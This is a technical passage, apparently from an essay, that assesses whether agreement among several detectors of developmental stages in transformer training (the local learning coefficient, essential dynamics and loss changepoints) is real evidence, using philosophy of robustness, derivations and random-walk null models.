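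A bend in the loss raises the probability of a stage from 30% to 43%, and an LLC plateau raises it to 62%, but the two together raise it only to 46%. Once the plateau is known, the bend lowers the probability because most learning-rate cuts bend the loss curve and most stages don't. If the analyst then checks the log and finds no cut, the plateau alone gives 80% and the two signals together give 96%. The detectors are independent within each row. They are dependent when there is no stage only because "no stage" includes both runs with a learning-rate cut and runs without one.

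A learning-rate cut and a stage could also both be real, since a cut might cause the model to reorganise. Schupbach counts two compatible hypotheses as rivals if, once we accept one, the evidence gives no further reason to accept the other. An analyst who finds a cut in the log at step 10,000 has therefore lost the main reason for thinking that a stage ended there, though one may still have.

Stegenga and Menon note that nearly all methods share some background theory, which is a problem only when a shared assumption could well be false. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues offered six kinds of evidence that the substance able to transform one type of bacterium into another was DNA, including chemical analysis, ultraviolet absorption and the effects of enzymes. All six relied on the same purified sample. Critics replied that the sample might contain up to 5% protein, too little for the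 chemical tests to detect, and that the protein might be the active part. Avery was right about DNA, even though the critics had found a real weakness in the argument. Similarly, doubt about the checkpoints that all the detectors share would weaken the triangulation argument, but would not show that the stages are unreal.

### Measures that ought to disagree

Psychologists faced a version of this problem when they tried to measure traits such as honesty or intelligence. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed that a good measure must have both convergent validity, meaning that different methods of measuring one trait should agree, and discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different traits should not agree too closely. Every score reflects the method as well as the trait, so a researcher needs at least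 two traits and two methods to separate their effects. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* gives ratings by parents, peers and teachers as examples of methods. If teachers' ratings of a child's honesty match their ratings of the child's intelligence better than they match the parents' ratings of honesty, the ratings probably reflect the teachers more than the child.

For training stages, the traits could be two events in the same network, such as the completion of word-pair learning and the formation of induction heads, and the methods would be the LLC and essential dynamics. Suppose a researcher trains thirty copies from different random starting weights, dates both events with both detectors, and finds that the two detectors' dates for induction heads correlate at 0.7 across the copies. That is poor evidence that either detector has located induction heads in particular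 if the LLC's dates for the two different events correlate at 0.8, because some runs may train faster than others, or the smoothing may shift all of the LLC's boundaries together. The 0.7 would be much stronger evidence if the LLC's dates for the two events correlated at only 0.2.

Disagreement can therefore be a good sign, but only if someone has said beforehand where the detectors should disagree. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) makes this part of robustness analysis, which it describes as finding what stays the same across several procedures, working out the conditions under which it does, and explaining any relevant failures. The LLC boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500 had no form nearby, and nobody has a theory that predicts this. A defender of the stages can count agreement as confirmation and attribute disagreement to the detectors measuring different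 things. If both responses are always available, no pattern of results counts against the stages.

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, argues that discussions of robustness dwell on famous successes, but when several methods are available for a question, their results usually conflict. For example, clinicians who watch how influenza outbreaks spread tend to conclude that the virus travels only by contact, while mathematical models and a study of passengers on a grounded aeroplane suggest that it can also travel through the air. Scientists have no agreed procedure for combining such results. Two methods can give opposite answers, or answers in such different terms that comparing them requires further assumptions. The stage detectors have both problems. The LLC estimates a volume exponent and essential dynamics describes the shape of a path, so saying that they found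 the same boundary already assumes that stages affect both.

### Rival explanations of a simultaneous change

The table lists explanations for why several signals might change at about the same step, starting with the one researchers hope to confirm. The remaining columns show whether an extra detector could expose each rival explanation by probably disagreeing with the others if that explanation were true.

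| Explanation | Adding the LLC to the loss | Adding essential dynamics to the LLC |
|---|---|---|
| The model's computation reorganises | The LLC should change, even if the loss does not | The path should turn, though some LLC boundaries have no form |
| Chance | Yes, if both detectors mark few boundaries and the match is narrow | Yes, on the same conditions |
| The same rule cuts two smooth curves | Only if the rules differ: line-fitting can break any curve, but a steadily rising LLC has no plateau | Weakly, because even a random walk produces turning points |
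| Noise in one checkpoint | Yes for an unrepresentative batch, no for a disturbance of the weights | Yes for noise in the LLC's random draws, no for a disturbance of the weights |
| A learning-rate or optimiser event | No | Seldom |
| A change in the data stream | Yes, if the loss comes from training batches, the LLC from a fixed sample, and the model itself has not changed | No, once the new data change what the model learns |
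| One large capability dominates every average | No, because the LLC estimate uses the average loss | Only in part, because the leading components follow the largest changes |

The learning-rate row matters most, because extra detectors help least there. While the learning rate is high, each update bounces the weights back and forth across the narrow directions of the loss landscape. When someone cuts the rate, the weights settle, the loss drops, the LLC chains start from a different kind of point, and the outputs stop fluctuating. All the signals correctly register a change in the weights, so their agreement can't distinguish a cut from a stage. Essential dynamics might do better, because if the cut only made the model move more slowly along the same path, the shape of the path would stay the same and no new form should appear. In practice, though, the settling could also turn the path.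 A similar problem arises when someone restarts a run and the optimiser, the procedure that computes the updates, loses its running averages of past gradients. Either event would be easier to find in the training log than with any detector.

A change in the data has an immediate effect and a delayed one. Suppose the stream switches from news articles to computer code at step 20,000. The training loss jumps at once because the examples are different, while a detector that uses a fixed sample should show no change at that step. As the model then learns from the code, its behaviour on the fixed sample drifts, and every signal may change. Adding the fixed-sample detector therefore exposes the immediate effect but not the delayed one.

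The last row describes a real change that researchers might misread. Copying from context improves predictions on so many tokens that its arrival can dominate the average loss, the LLC estimate built from that average, and the components with the most variation. All three detectors would mark a boundary when copying arrives, and all might miss five smaller skills that arrive at other times. The boundary would be in the right place for one skill, but it would not show that the whole model had entered a new period.

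### The rival that nobody listed

This approach depends on having a good list of rival explanations, which can be hard to draw up. Wimsatt gives an example from the debate about group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups as well as on individuals. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection, nearly all of which predicted that it would seldom matter. But in his own experiments with flour beetles, group selection was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection. He went back to the models and found five common assumptions, all of them unrealistic and all working against group selection. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all five. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so bias against it doesn't explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames habits of simplification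 that the modellers shared.

The models differed in most of their other assumptions, so their agreement eliminated some rival explanations, but not those built into the assumptions they shared, which nobody had listed. Biologists made a similar mistake with the mesosome, a supposed structure inside bacteria. In the 1950s and 1960s they saw it in several species, with both electron and light microscopes. According to Stegenga and Menon, the methods shared a technique for preparing the samples. New preparation methods later helped convince most scientists that the mesosome was an artefact. In both cases, it was more useful to ask what the methods had in common than how they differed.

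Defenders can reply that researchers can make progress with an incomplete list of rivals. In modelling, *Derivational Robustness and Independence* distinguishes increasing confidence, which does not require independent assumptions, from reaching high confidence, which requires showing that every false assumption is independent. Schupbach's equation supports the first claim, since eliminating H′ raises the probability of H whatever the catch-all contains. But it also raises the probability of the catch-all if the unlisted rivals predict agreement as well as H does. In the example with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, eliminating the learning-rate cut would then leave the stage at 67% and the unlisted rivals at 33%, so the odds between them would still be two to one. Eliminating more listed rivals will not improve those odds unless some new result is less likely under the unlisted rivals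 than under the stage.

A better reply is that people who train networks can make unusually complete lists of rival explanations. Brown could not look up what his pollen contained, but a researcher can read the code and find the learning-rate schedule, the order of the data, the checkpoint spacing and the smoothing settings. The resulting list of events imposed on the run is nearly complete, but it omits effects that arise inside training and that nobody has yet described. The analyst must also foresee how the smoothing will affect three different signals, which is harder than knowing that the smoothing is there.

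Agreement can also help in a way that doesn't depend on the list. Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, distinguishes how strong evidence is from how secure we are in claiming that it is evidence at all, given that our assumptions about the test may fail. The LLC's theoretical basis is doubtful in mid-training, but essential dynamics does not need it. If the LLC proves unreliable for that reason, a form at the same step would still be some evidence of a change, though it may add little if the LLC's assumptions hold.

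### One detector or two

The same question affects a defence of triangulation that does not use Bayesian reasoning. Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016), in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, start from W. E. B. Du Bois's 1899 study of Black households in Philadelphia. Du Bois had four doubtful ways to estimate a family's income, including the family's own statement and the appearance of the home, and he accepted the bracket that most of them supported. They compare this strategy with choosing one method at random and sticking to it. Suppose there are four income brackets and three methods, one of which is always right while the other two pick a bracket at random. Taking the most popular answer, with ties broken at random, succeeds 9 times in 16, while choosing one method succeeds 8 times in 16. A researcher who does not know which detector to trust therefore has some reason to use them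 all.

The advantage depends on the guesses being independent. If the two guessing methods always give the same answer, they outvote the reliable one whenever they are wrong, and the majority is right only 1 time in 4. Heesen and colleagues leave the general problem of correlated error to future work but suggest counting methods that almost always agree as one. In this example that raises the success rate to 5 in 8, the same as choosing one of the two remaining methods at random. Trpin's *Against methodological gambling* recommends withholding judgement when methods disagree, which also avoids guessing at a tie.

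For stage detectors, though, whether two should count as one depends on the rival explanation. The loss on the current training batches and the loss on a fixed test set are almost the same measurement, and their boundaries would nearly always coincide. An analyst who judged them by their overall correlation would count them as one and learn nothing from the second. But suppose the training loss bends at step 12,000, and the analyst gives 50% to a stage, 30% to a run of unusually easy batches and 20% to other explanations. Easy batches would rarely bend the test loss, so say it bends with probability 0.05 in that case and 0.9 in the others. If it does bend, the probability of a stage rises to 70%. By contrast, the LLC and essential dynamics use different calculations and might have a low overall correlation, but they would count as one detector when the rival is a learning-rate cut.

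A full probability calculation that treated each rival separately would give the same results as Schupbach's method. Stegenga and Menon disagree with Schupbach mainly about whether conditional independence is a sound account of one kind of independent evidence, and they accept that researchers can seldom check whether it holds. The practical disagreement is over whether to estimate one overall rate of shared false alarms or a separate rate for each cause. Separate rates seem better for causes that can be named, because evidence from the run can then rule them out. In the copying example, a 2% rate of shared false alarms limited the factor from agreement to 50. If learning-rate and optimiser events account for three quarters of those false alarms, finding no such events in the log raises the limit to about 200. The remaining quarter includes rivals that nobody has named, and listing the known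 rivals can't show how large that share is.

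## How much the three signals have in common

A researcher can predict some shared false alarms because each signal is calculated from known inputs with a known formula. For example, if the path of the outputs completely determined the loss curve, a turn in the path would often come with a bend in the curve whatever the network was learning, and agreement between the two would be weak evidence of a real stage. The formulas show how close each pair of signals comes to this kind of dependence.

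### What goes into each signal

Every signal is calculated from the weights at a checkpoint, but the calculations differ after that. The table shows the inputs for the language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to one possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities.

| Signal | Weights | Evaluation data | Outputs | Uses the loss function? |
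|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | The checkpoint | 100,000 held-out lines of text | All 5,000 logits at every position | Yes |
| LLC | The checkpoint and 4,000 nearby settings (20 chains of 200 steps) | Batches from 1 million held-out lines | All 5,000 logits at every position, for every setting | Yes, to steer the chains and to score them |
| Essential dynamics | The checkpoint | 10,000 positions, each from a different text | One logit per position | No |

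The 100,000 lines in the first row are also the first tenth of the million lines used for the LLC. This overlap matters little for stage detection because the text is the same at every checkpoint, so an odd passage would shift both signals throughout the run rather than at one step.

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a smaller transformer, with about 50,000 weights, on artificial regression problems. Each text is a list of eight examples, and each example pairs four input numbers with a weighted sum of them plus some noise. The weights of the sum differ from list to list, so the network has to infer them from the earlier examples. For this network, the LLC curve comes from 190 checkpoints, about half of them spaced logarithmically, while the essential dynamics come from 5,000 evenly spaced ones. Because the sets differ, a fault in one saved checkpoint need not affect both signals, although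 a disturbance of the run itself would.

### The loss as a distance

The regression network's loss is the average squared error of its predictions, and this ties it closely to the path of the outputs. Let a(t) be the list of the network's N predictions on the plotted inputs at step t, and let f* be the list of correct answers. Then, as Hoogland and colleagues point out,

N · loss(t) = ‖a(t) − f*‖².

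The loss on those inputs is the squared distance from the path to one fixed point. The whole path and the correct answers therefore determine the loss curve exactly, and the loss stops changing if the path stops.

The reverse does not hold, because many paths have the same distances to f*. A form also concerns the distance to a different point, the centre Q that the path briefly circles. Expanding the square gives

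‖a − f*‖² = ‖a − Q‖² − 2(a − Q)·(f* − Q) + ‖f* − Q‖².

At a form, the distance to Q is momentarily constant, so N times the loss changes at the rate −2a′·(f* − Q), where a′ is the velocity of the path. Suppose the path circles Q = (0, 0) at a distance of 1 and the target is at (3, 0). When the path passes (0, 1), heading right at speed 1, its squared distance to the target is 10 and is falling at a rate of 6. The essential dynamics would show a form while the loss fell steeply. In the language model, too, the test loss kept falling smoothly through both forms. A form therefore does not imply a bend in the loss, and when the two coincide, it is not because of the formula.

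The link is even looser in the actual experiments. For each list of examples, the regression network produces 80 numbers, but the loss depends on only 8 of them. Hoogland and colleagues included all 80 in the essential dynamics, so the path could turn solely because of changes in the 72 that don't affect the loss.

Language models use cross-entropy, the average of the per-token loss described at the start, which depends on the logits but is not a squared distance. Adding the same amount to every logit at a position moves the path but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, logits of 2 and 0 give a loss of 0.127 when the first token is correct, and so do logits of 7 and 5, although the two outputs are about 7 apart. Nobody could recompute the loss from the data behind the language model's plots either, because they include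 only one of the 5,000 logits at each position and the loss needs all of them.

### What three components leave out

Keeping only three principal components further weakens the connection between the signals. In the language model, the components account for 56, 15 and 7 per cent of the variation in the outputs across checkpoints, and in the regression network they account for 65, 8 and 5 per cent. In both cases, the plots omit the remaining 22 per cent.

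With squared error, the loss is proportional to the squared distance to the target, which is the sum of a part within the three plotted directions and a part outside them. If the outputs are 3 units from the target within the plotted directions and 4 units from it outside them, the squared distance is 9 + 16 = 25. The network could cut the loss by 64 per cent without moving the plotted point, by removing the part outside the plotted directions. It could also move the plotted point around a circle centred on the target's projection without changing the loss.

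The percentages are averages over the whole run, and the outputs usually move furthest early on. A reorganisation late in training, when the outputs change little, could fall almost entirely within the missing 22 per cent. The components also depend on every checkpoint, so extending the run can rotate the principal directions, and a turn near step 1,000 may become sharper or disappear. The loss and the LLC at step 1,000 would stay the same. Essential dynamics is therefore a partly separate check on the other two signals, but a less stable one.

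### The slope of the loss inside the LLC

The LLC uses the loss function much more than essential dynamics does, but it does not use the absolute level of the loss. The estimator subtracts the checkpoint's loss from the average loss nearby, so adding a constant to the loss everywhere changes neither that difference nor how likely the chains are to visit each point. Points with equal loss can also have different LLCs, as the minima of the quadratic and quartic toy losses do.

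This separation is clean only at a minimum, and researchers apply the estimator during training, when the loss still has a slope. The derivation below is new here and does not come from the stage papers. It takes a single weight and assumes that the loss is exactly quadratic near the checkpoint and that the chains sample perfectly. Let u be the distance from the checkpoint, and let the loss be

L + g·u + (h/2)·u²,

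where g is the slope and h the curvature. Write b for the product nβ and c for the localisation strength, which was γ in the earlier formula. The chains then draw u with probability proportional to

exp( −b·(g·u + h·u²/2) − c·u²/2 ).

This is a normal distribution with variance 1/A and mean −bg/A, where A = bh + c. The average excess loss is g times the mean, plus h/2 times the sum of the variance and the squared mean. Multiplying by b gives

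estimate = bh/(2A) − (bg)²·(bh + 2c)/(2A²).

At a minimum, where g = 0, and with negligible localisation, the estimate is 1/2, as it should be for one quadratic direction. The second term is the error that the slope introduces. If the curvature is positive, this term equals

b · g²/(2h) · (1 − c²/A²),

and g²/(2h) is the height of the checkpoint above the bottom of the local bowl. The slope can therefore lower the estimate by at most nβ times the loss that the network could still remove by sliding to the bottom. With many weights, the contributions add up over the principal directions of curvature, and the same limit applies to the total height as long as none of the curvatures is negative.

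The next table uses a slope of 0.5 and a curvature of 10.

| nβ | Localisation c | Curvature term | Slope term | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 21.7 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 21.7 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Strong localisation shrinks the slope term, which helps to explain why it prevents large negative estimates. But it shrinks the curvature term even faster, so the slope accounts for a larger share of the estimate. Reducing nβ works better, lowering the slope term from about 71 per cent of the curvature term when nβ is 21.7 to about 21 per cent when nβ is 5. At 72,000, the value that theory recommends for a million examples, the ratio would be far higher.

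Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training where the weights move continuously downhill, the loss falls at a rate of exactly g². The slope term is then proportional to the steepness of the loss curve. If the slope in the second row of the table falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while the curvature stays the same, the estimate rises from 0.10 to 0.33 and levels off as the loss levels off. A plateau detector could mark a boundary there, and a line-fitting detector could find a bend in the loss, even though the geometry of the landscape had not changed.

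Real training departs from this picture. Both networks used versions of Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, so the loss does not fall at a rate of exactly g². The assumption of perfect sampling is less of a problem. With the language model's step size of 0.001 and a localisation strength of 100, a chain covers at least 5 per cent of the remaining distance to its average position at each step, so 200 steps are enough for it to settle. (Hoogland and colleagues give the localisation strength as 100 in one place and 200 in another. The larger value would make the chains settle faster.)

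The slope term could explain some boundaries more easily than others. A flattening loss can produce a plateau in a rising LLC curve, and the language model's boundaries at steps 900 and 17,000 are plateaus of this kind. The loss fell by 2.33 in the first 900 steps and by only 1.22 in the next 5,600, so it flattened considerably around step 900. The LLC curve changes direction at steps 6,500 and 8,500, and a flattening loss cannot explain why the LLC fell between them.

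### Stages in which the LLC and the loss both fall

In the tables of Hoogland and colleagues, the LLC rises as the loss falls in some stages but falls with it in three others, so the LLC is not just the loss curve in another form. In the language model, the loss fell by 0.18 and the LLC by 1.57 between steps 6,500 and 8,500. In the regression network, the loss fell by 0.07 and the LLC by 12.3 between steps 40,000 and 126,000, and the loss fell by 0.05 and the LLC by 44.1 between steps 126,000 and 320,000.

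The regression settings imply that nβ was about 67. Given the limit on the slope term, a changing slope could account for the whole fall of 44.1 only if the network at step 320,000 sat at least 0.66 above the bottom of its local bowl. But the loss fell by only 0.029 in the rest of the run, less than a twentieth of that height, even though the learning rate was declining, which usually lets a network settle. For the fall of 12.3, the required height is 0.18, and the loss fell by about 0.08 in the rest of training. So in the quadratic picture a changing slope cannot fully explain either fall, and the LLC must contain information that the loss curve lacks.

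Sampling noise is also too small to explain the larger fall. Hoogland and colleagues repeated the regression estimates with different random draws and found a standard deviation of about 4.2, averaged over training. The fall of 44.1 is more than ten times that, and the fall of 12.3 is about three times.

The evidence from the language model is weaker. With nβ at 21.7, a fall of 1.57 in the LLC requires a height of only 0.07, and the loss fell by another 0.74 after step 8,500. A temporarily steeper loss could therefore have produced the whole dip. This is a problem for the triangulation argument because two of the language model's four boundaries come from the dip, including the one at step 6,500 that has a form nearby.

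The falls in the regression network's LLC have a plausible structural explanation. During those stages, many weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale the activity passing through the network, shrank towards zero, although the training objective did not penalise large weights. When such a weight is exactly zero, the weights that multiply its output have no effect on the loss, and each unused weight can lower the LLC by 1/2. Hoogland and colleagues suggest this explanation but do not show that it accounts for the size of the falls. It would also explain why the loss barely changed, since losing unneeded weights has little effect on it.

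The LLC also differs from simpler measures of curvature. From about step 20,000 to step 40,000 of the regression run, the LLC rose while the largest curvature and the sum of the curvatures fell. Those statistics revealed only two of the network's four boundaries. A possible reason is that the curvature term in the one-weight formula can never exceed 1/2 in any direction, so making a steep direction steeper barely changes the LLC, though it may dominate a measure of the largest curvature.

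### Sampling temperature as resolution

The choice of nβ also affects which features of the data the LLC can detect. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) treat the source of the text as a table of the probability of each continuation after each context. They split this table into patterns, called modes, and rank them by strength. For the simplest kind of word pair, the strength is the square root of the pair's probability, so a pair with a probability of one in 10,000 has a strength of 0.01.

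They then delete the weaker modes and ask how much the LLC estimate would change if the text came from the simplified source. Their theorem has two main conditions, which must hold everywhere the chains go. The gradient of the loss must differ by less than some amount A between the two sources, and the loss itself by less than some amount B. With a constant step size and large enough samples, the two estimates then differ by less than about

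nβ·Q·A / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβ·B,

where Q bounds the slope of the loss and M its curvature. If this is small, LLC estimates cannot distinguish the full source from the simplified one. Raising nβ makes the bound larger unless A and B shrink, which means deleting fewer modes. Chen and Murfet therefore describe the inverse temperature β as a control on resolution, with higher values registering rarer patterns.

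The one-weight formula has the same control. Its curvature term, bh/(2(bh + c)), is close to 1/2 when the curvature is well above c/b and close to zero when it is well below. For the language model, c/b is about 4.6, or 9.2 with the larger localisation strength. Raising nβ lowers this threshold, so the estimate counts flatter directions, but it also increases the slope term relative to the curvature term. Finer resolution therefore brings more contamination from the loss curve.

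The theorem may not apply to the networks in question, because it requires the curvature to stay below γ/(nβ). Recent experiments on Pythia-6.9B, a public language model with 6.9 billion weights, used nβ = 10 and γ = 300, so the limit was 30. Chen and Murfet could find no curvature measurements for large transformers, but they cite a largest value of 150 for a small image network. Halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit to 120, which is still below 150. Meeting the condition also distorts the estimate. If every curvature is below γ/(nβ), the curvature term is less than 1/4 in every direction, whereas its theoretical value is 1/2, so the guarantee holds only when localisation has removed at least half of the quantity that the estimate is supposed to measure.

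The chains may also move further from the checkpoint than the theorem covers. The language model's LLC estimate rose by about 58 over the whole run. If it began near zero, dividing by nβ gives an average excess loss of about 2.7 for the draws around the final checkpoint. The model's own loss at step 900 was only 2.14 above its final loss, so the sampled weights were worse, on average, than the model at step 900. The theorem's conditions would have to hold for all of these weights. The estimate probably describes more than the immediate neighbourhood of the checkpoint.

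B matters most for judging what the signals share, because it limits the difference in the loss itself. Where the theorem applies, the small modes have little effect on the loss at the weights the chains visit, including the checkpoint, so both the LLC and the loss curve are likely to miss the patterns that the theorem describes. If a network suddenly learned a rare pattern, both detectors could miss it, and their agreement would be poor evidence that nothing had happened.

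Chen and Murfet also suggest why LLC estimates behave sensibly away from a minimum. A checkpoint may not minimise the full loss, but it may minimise the loss on the modes that the network has already learned. They say this does not completely settle the matter. The explanation is weakest when the loss is falling fast. If the checkpoint minimised the simplified loss, the theorem's first condition would keep the gradient of the full loss below A, and under gradient flow the loss could fall no faster than A². A steep loss curve would therefore require a large A, which makes the bound useless, so the slope term remains a serious concern in the steep parts of training.

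Varying nβ could help show which boundaries depend on the slope. When localisation dominates, halving nβ roughly halves the curvature term but reduces the slope term to about a quarter, so a boundary that the slope created should fade faster than one that reflects the geometry. Chen and Murfet note that researchers have not studied the effect of β much beyond choosing a value that works.

### Validation measures that reuse the loss

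Some of the measures that Hoogland and colleagues checked their boundaries against also use the loss, so they can inherit its problems.

The n-gram score divides the ordinary loss at position n by the loss on the last token of 1,000 common n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. Hoogland and colleagues chose a ratio so that general improvement would not look like progress on n-grams. The ratio cancels improvement that reduces both losses in proportion, but not improvement that lowers both by the same amount. If losses of 4 and 2 each fall by 1, the score rises from 2 to 3, though the model has made no special progress on common n-grams. The in-context learning score subtracts one loss from another, so an equal fall in both leaves it unchanged, but it would shrink if both fell in proportion.

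The language model's boundary at step 900 relies most on such measures. At that step, the model's predictions were closest to plain word-pair frequencies, as measured by cross-entropy, and removing the positional embedding (the weights that represent a token's position in the text) began to raise the loss. The n-gram scores then improved over the next stage. The composition scores, a different kind of measure that uses only the weights, also changed near step 900, as the attention heads that later became induction heads began to connect with earlier heads.

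| Validation measure | What it uses | Built from the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning score | Loss at the 500th token minus loss at the 50th | Yes |
| n-gram score | Ratio of two losses | Yes |
| Test loss without the positional embedding | The same loss, with some weights set to zero | Yes |
| Error on unusually large inputs (regression) | Squared error on altered data | Yes |
| Curvature statistics (regression) | Second derivatives of the loss | Yes |
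| Bigram score | Cross-entropy against word-pair frequencies | Partly: the same formula with a different target |
| Average squared prediction (regression) | Outputs only | No, but it shares outputs with essential dynamics |
| Previous-token and prefix-matching scores | Attention patterns on 10,000 random token sequences | No |
| Attention entropy and variability (regression) | How concentrated the attention is, and how much it varies between inputs | No |
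| Composition scores | Weights of pairs of attention heads | No |
| Weight norms and normalisation weights | Weights only | No |

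## How much agreement would appear without any stages

Two signals might change together because they share inputs, but that doesn't establish how often two detectors would mark the same step in a run without stages. Estimating this rate requires a null model, which is a simulated or calculated run without stages, analysed with the same detectors and settings as the real run. All three detectors can report boundaries in such a run, and whether those boundaries coincide depends partly on the analyst's choices.

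### Random walks turn too

A random walk is a path that moves by a new random amount at every step, whatever it did before. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what principal component analysis does to such a path in a very large number of dimensions. Two points on the path share all the random moves made before the earlier of them. In many dimensions these moves are nearly at right angles to one another, so the similarity between the points at steps s and t depends only on the smaller of s and t. The components follow from these similarities, so they are almost the same for every random walk. For a walk of n steps, the position along component k at step t is proportional to

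(1/k) · cos(πkt/n).

Component 1 moves steadily from one extreme to the other. Component 2 turns back halfway through the run, and component 3 turns at one third and two thirds, although nothing special happens to the walk at those steps.

Component k accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variation. The language model's shares are close to these:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
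| Random walk | 61% | 15% | 7% |
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% |
| Regression network | 65% | 8% | 5% |

Two of the published forms also fall near a point where component 3 of a random walk would turn, one third of the way through training. The language model has a form at step 17,700, and a third of its 50,000 steps is about 16,700. The regression network has a form at step 168,900, and a third of its 500,000 steps is about 166,700.

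The result holds for random moves with any distribution that has zero mean and finite variance, as long as they spread over far more directions than there are steps. Momentum, which many optimisers use, makes no difference in a long run. If something pulls the walk towards a minimum, the components are still waves, though the variation spreads over more of them. If the walk drifts steadily in one direction, component 1 follows the drift and the other components behave like those of a walk without drift. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also examined the weights of two image classifiers during training, and found that the variation was distributed much as in a random walk with drift.

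The first version of Hoogland and colleagues' paper says that wave-like components should be "understood as the null hypothesis" for essential dynamics, so a turning point alone is not evidence of a developmental event. They cite M. Shinn's 2023 paper on "phantom oscillations" for the same result. They also plotted the first four components of both networks beside those of a simulated walk with 10,000 dimensions and 5,000 steps. Many of the networks' components looked like the walk's waves for only part of training. They also warn against dismissing the stages because some components look like waves, since a few wave-like stages can dominate the plots while others follow a different pattern.

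A departure from regular waves shows that training was not a uniform random walk, but it could still have been a random walk that slowed down. If the outputs wander at random for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps and then stop, the same method puts the turn of component 2 at about step 6,600 and the turns of component 3 at about 4,000 and 8,000. The language model has a form at step 7,000, so an early turn does not rule out a random walk. However, the first three components of the slowing walk account for 78, 10 and 4 per cent of the variation, which does not match the language model's shares. Neither the uniform walk nor the slowing walk reproduces both the early turn and the shares.

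The turn's recurrence across models is weak evidence of stages for the same reason. Catherine Olsson and colleagues saw the turn in components 1 and 2 in transformers with up to 13 billion weights. But any uniform random walk traces a parabola in those two components, so a turn would appear in every model whether or not it had stages. The timing of the turn is more informative than its presence. Olsson and colleagues saw a sharp point, but Hoogland and colleagues used more checkpoints and found a smooth vertex, so a coarse set of checkpoints can create a false cusp.

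### What a form requires beyond a turn

A form needs a cusp or a vertex at the same step in all three pairwise plots. The formula for the waves shows whether a uniform walk can meet this condition. Treating each plot as an exact curve and finding where its curvature peaks or dips gives these positions:

| Components plotted | Vertices, as a fraction of the run |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.32, 0.68 |
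| 2 and 3 | 0.37, 0.50, 0.63 |

No step appears in all three rows, so an ideal walk has no form. This supports Hoogland and colleagues' decision to ignore features that appear in only one plot. But a walk nearly has a form about one third of the way through the run, where two plots have vertices at nearly the same step. In a run of 50,000 steps, these vertices fall at about 16,000 and 18,400, on either side of the language model's form at 17,700. In a run of 500,000 steps, they fall at about 160,000 and 184,000, on either side of the regression network's form at 168,900. The plot of components 1 and 2 is the most useful for telling these forms from a walk, because the walk has no vertex near that point in that plot.

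Hoogland and colleagues offer further checks, mainly to test whether smoothing created the forms. They computed the squared distance from the unsmoothed outputs to the centre of each form, and in the plots they show, this distance has a flat bottom near the form. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a flat bottom in their sense means only that the first three derivatives of the distance are zero, and the centre has three coordinates, which can almost always be chosen to meet those three conditions. Nearly every step of a random walk therefore has some centre for which the distance is flat. The check is still somewhat informative, because Hoogland and colleagues took their centres from the pairwise plots and did not solve for flatness. It would have been more informative if they had fixed the centres using one set of inputs and measured the distances on another.

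The other check is that each component at a form must either be turning or have the same value as the centre. For the language model, the pairs to compare were 109 and 99, −31 and −21, and 33 and 33. For the regression network, they were 45 and 45, 64 and 61, and 68 and 63. The values in each pair are fairly close, but it is hard to judge how close without applying the same procedure to simulated walks.

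### Cutting the run short

A uniform walk's waves stretch to fit the length of the run. Repeating the principal component analysis on only the first 30,000 of the language model's 50,000 steps would therefore help show whether the form at step 17,700 marks a real reorganisation of the network. If the outputs followed a uniform walk, the turns of component 3 would move from steps 16,700 and 33,300 to steps 10,000 and 20,000. A real reorganisation can't depend on how long training later continues, so a form that marks one should stay at about 17,700. If the form moved to about 10,600, keeping its place at 35 per cent of the run, it would almost certainly be a product of the analysis. The test needs no new training, because the checkpoints already exist.

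A turn that moves in proportion to the length of the run is a sign of an artefact. A genuine form may also move a little, because removing the last 20,000 steps can rotate the principal components.

But a slowing walk can pass this test if the run is cut only once. In the example where the walk stops after 10,000 steps, cutting the run from 50,000 steps to 30,000 moves the turn of component 2 only from about 6,600 to about 6,500, while cutting it to 10,000 moves the turn to 5,000. An analyst should therefore repeat the analysis at several lengths, including one that ends soon after the supposed boundary.

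### Boundaries in smooth curves

The position of a changepoint can depend on later steps, even though the loss at each step doesn't. Suppose the loss falls smoothly and gradually flattens, following part of a parabola when plotted against the logarithm of the step. This curve has no natural boundary, but a single straight line fits it badly. Breaking the line in the middle of the range reduces the squared error by 94 per cent, and using two breaks reduces it by 99 per cent. The line-fitting procedure will therefore return at least one boundary unless the penalty for adding breaks is very large.

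On an axis from step 100 to step 50,000, a break at the midpoint in log time falls at about step 2,200. Starting the axis at step 1,000 moves the break to about step 7,100, and ending the original axis at step 10,000 moves it to step 1,000. Cutting the run short is therefore a useful test of loss changepoints as well.

The plateau rule for the LLC is safer in this respect, because a steadily rising curve has no plateau. False plateaus come mainly from noise that survives the smoothing, and they are most likely when the LLC is rising slowly, since a small wiggle can then bring the slope to zero. The language model's LLC rose by 22.5 between steps 900 and 6,500, an average slope of 11.4 per unit of natural log time. Between steps 17,000 and 50,000 it rose by 1.77, an average slope of 1.6. If smoothing left a wiggle that repeated each time the step number grew by 35 per cent, the wiggle would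 need an amplitude of 0.54 to bring the slope to zero in the earlier period, but only 0.08 in the later one. Hoogland and colleagues saw possible further plateaus after step 17,000, but drew no conclusions from them because the late estimates were noisy.

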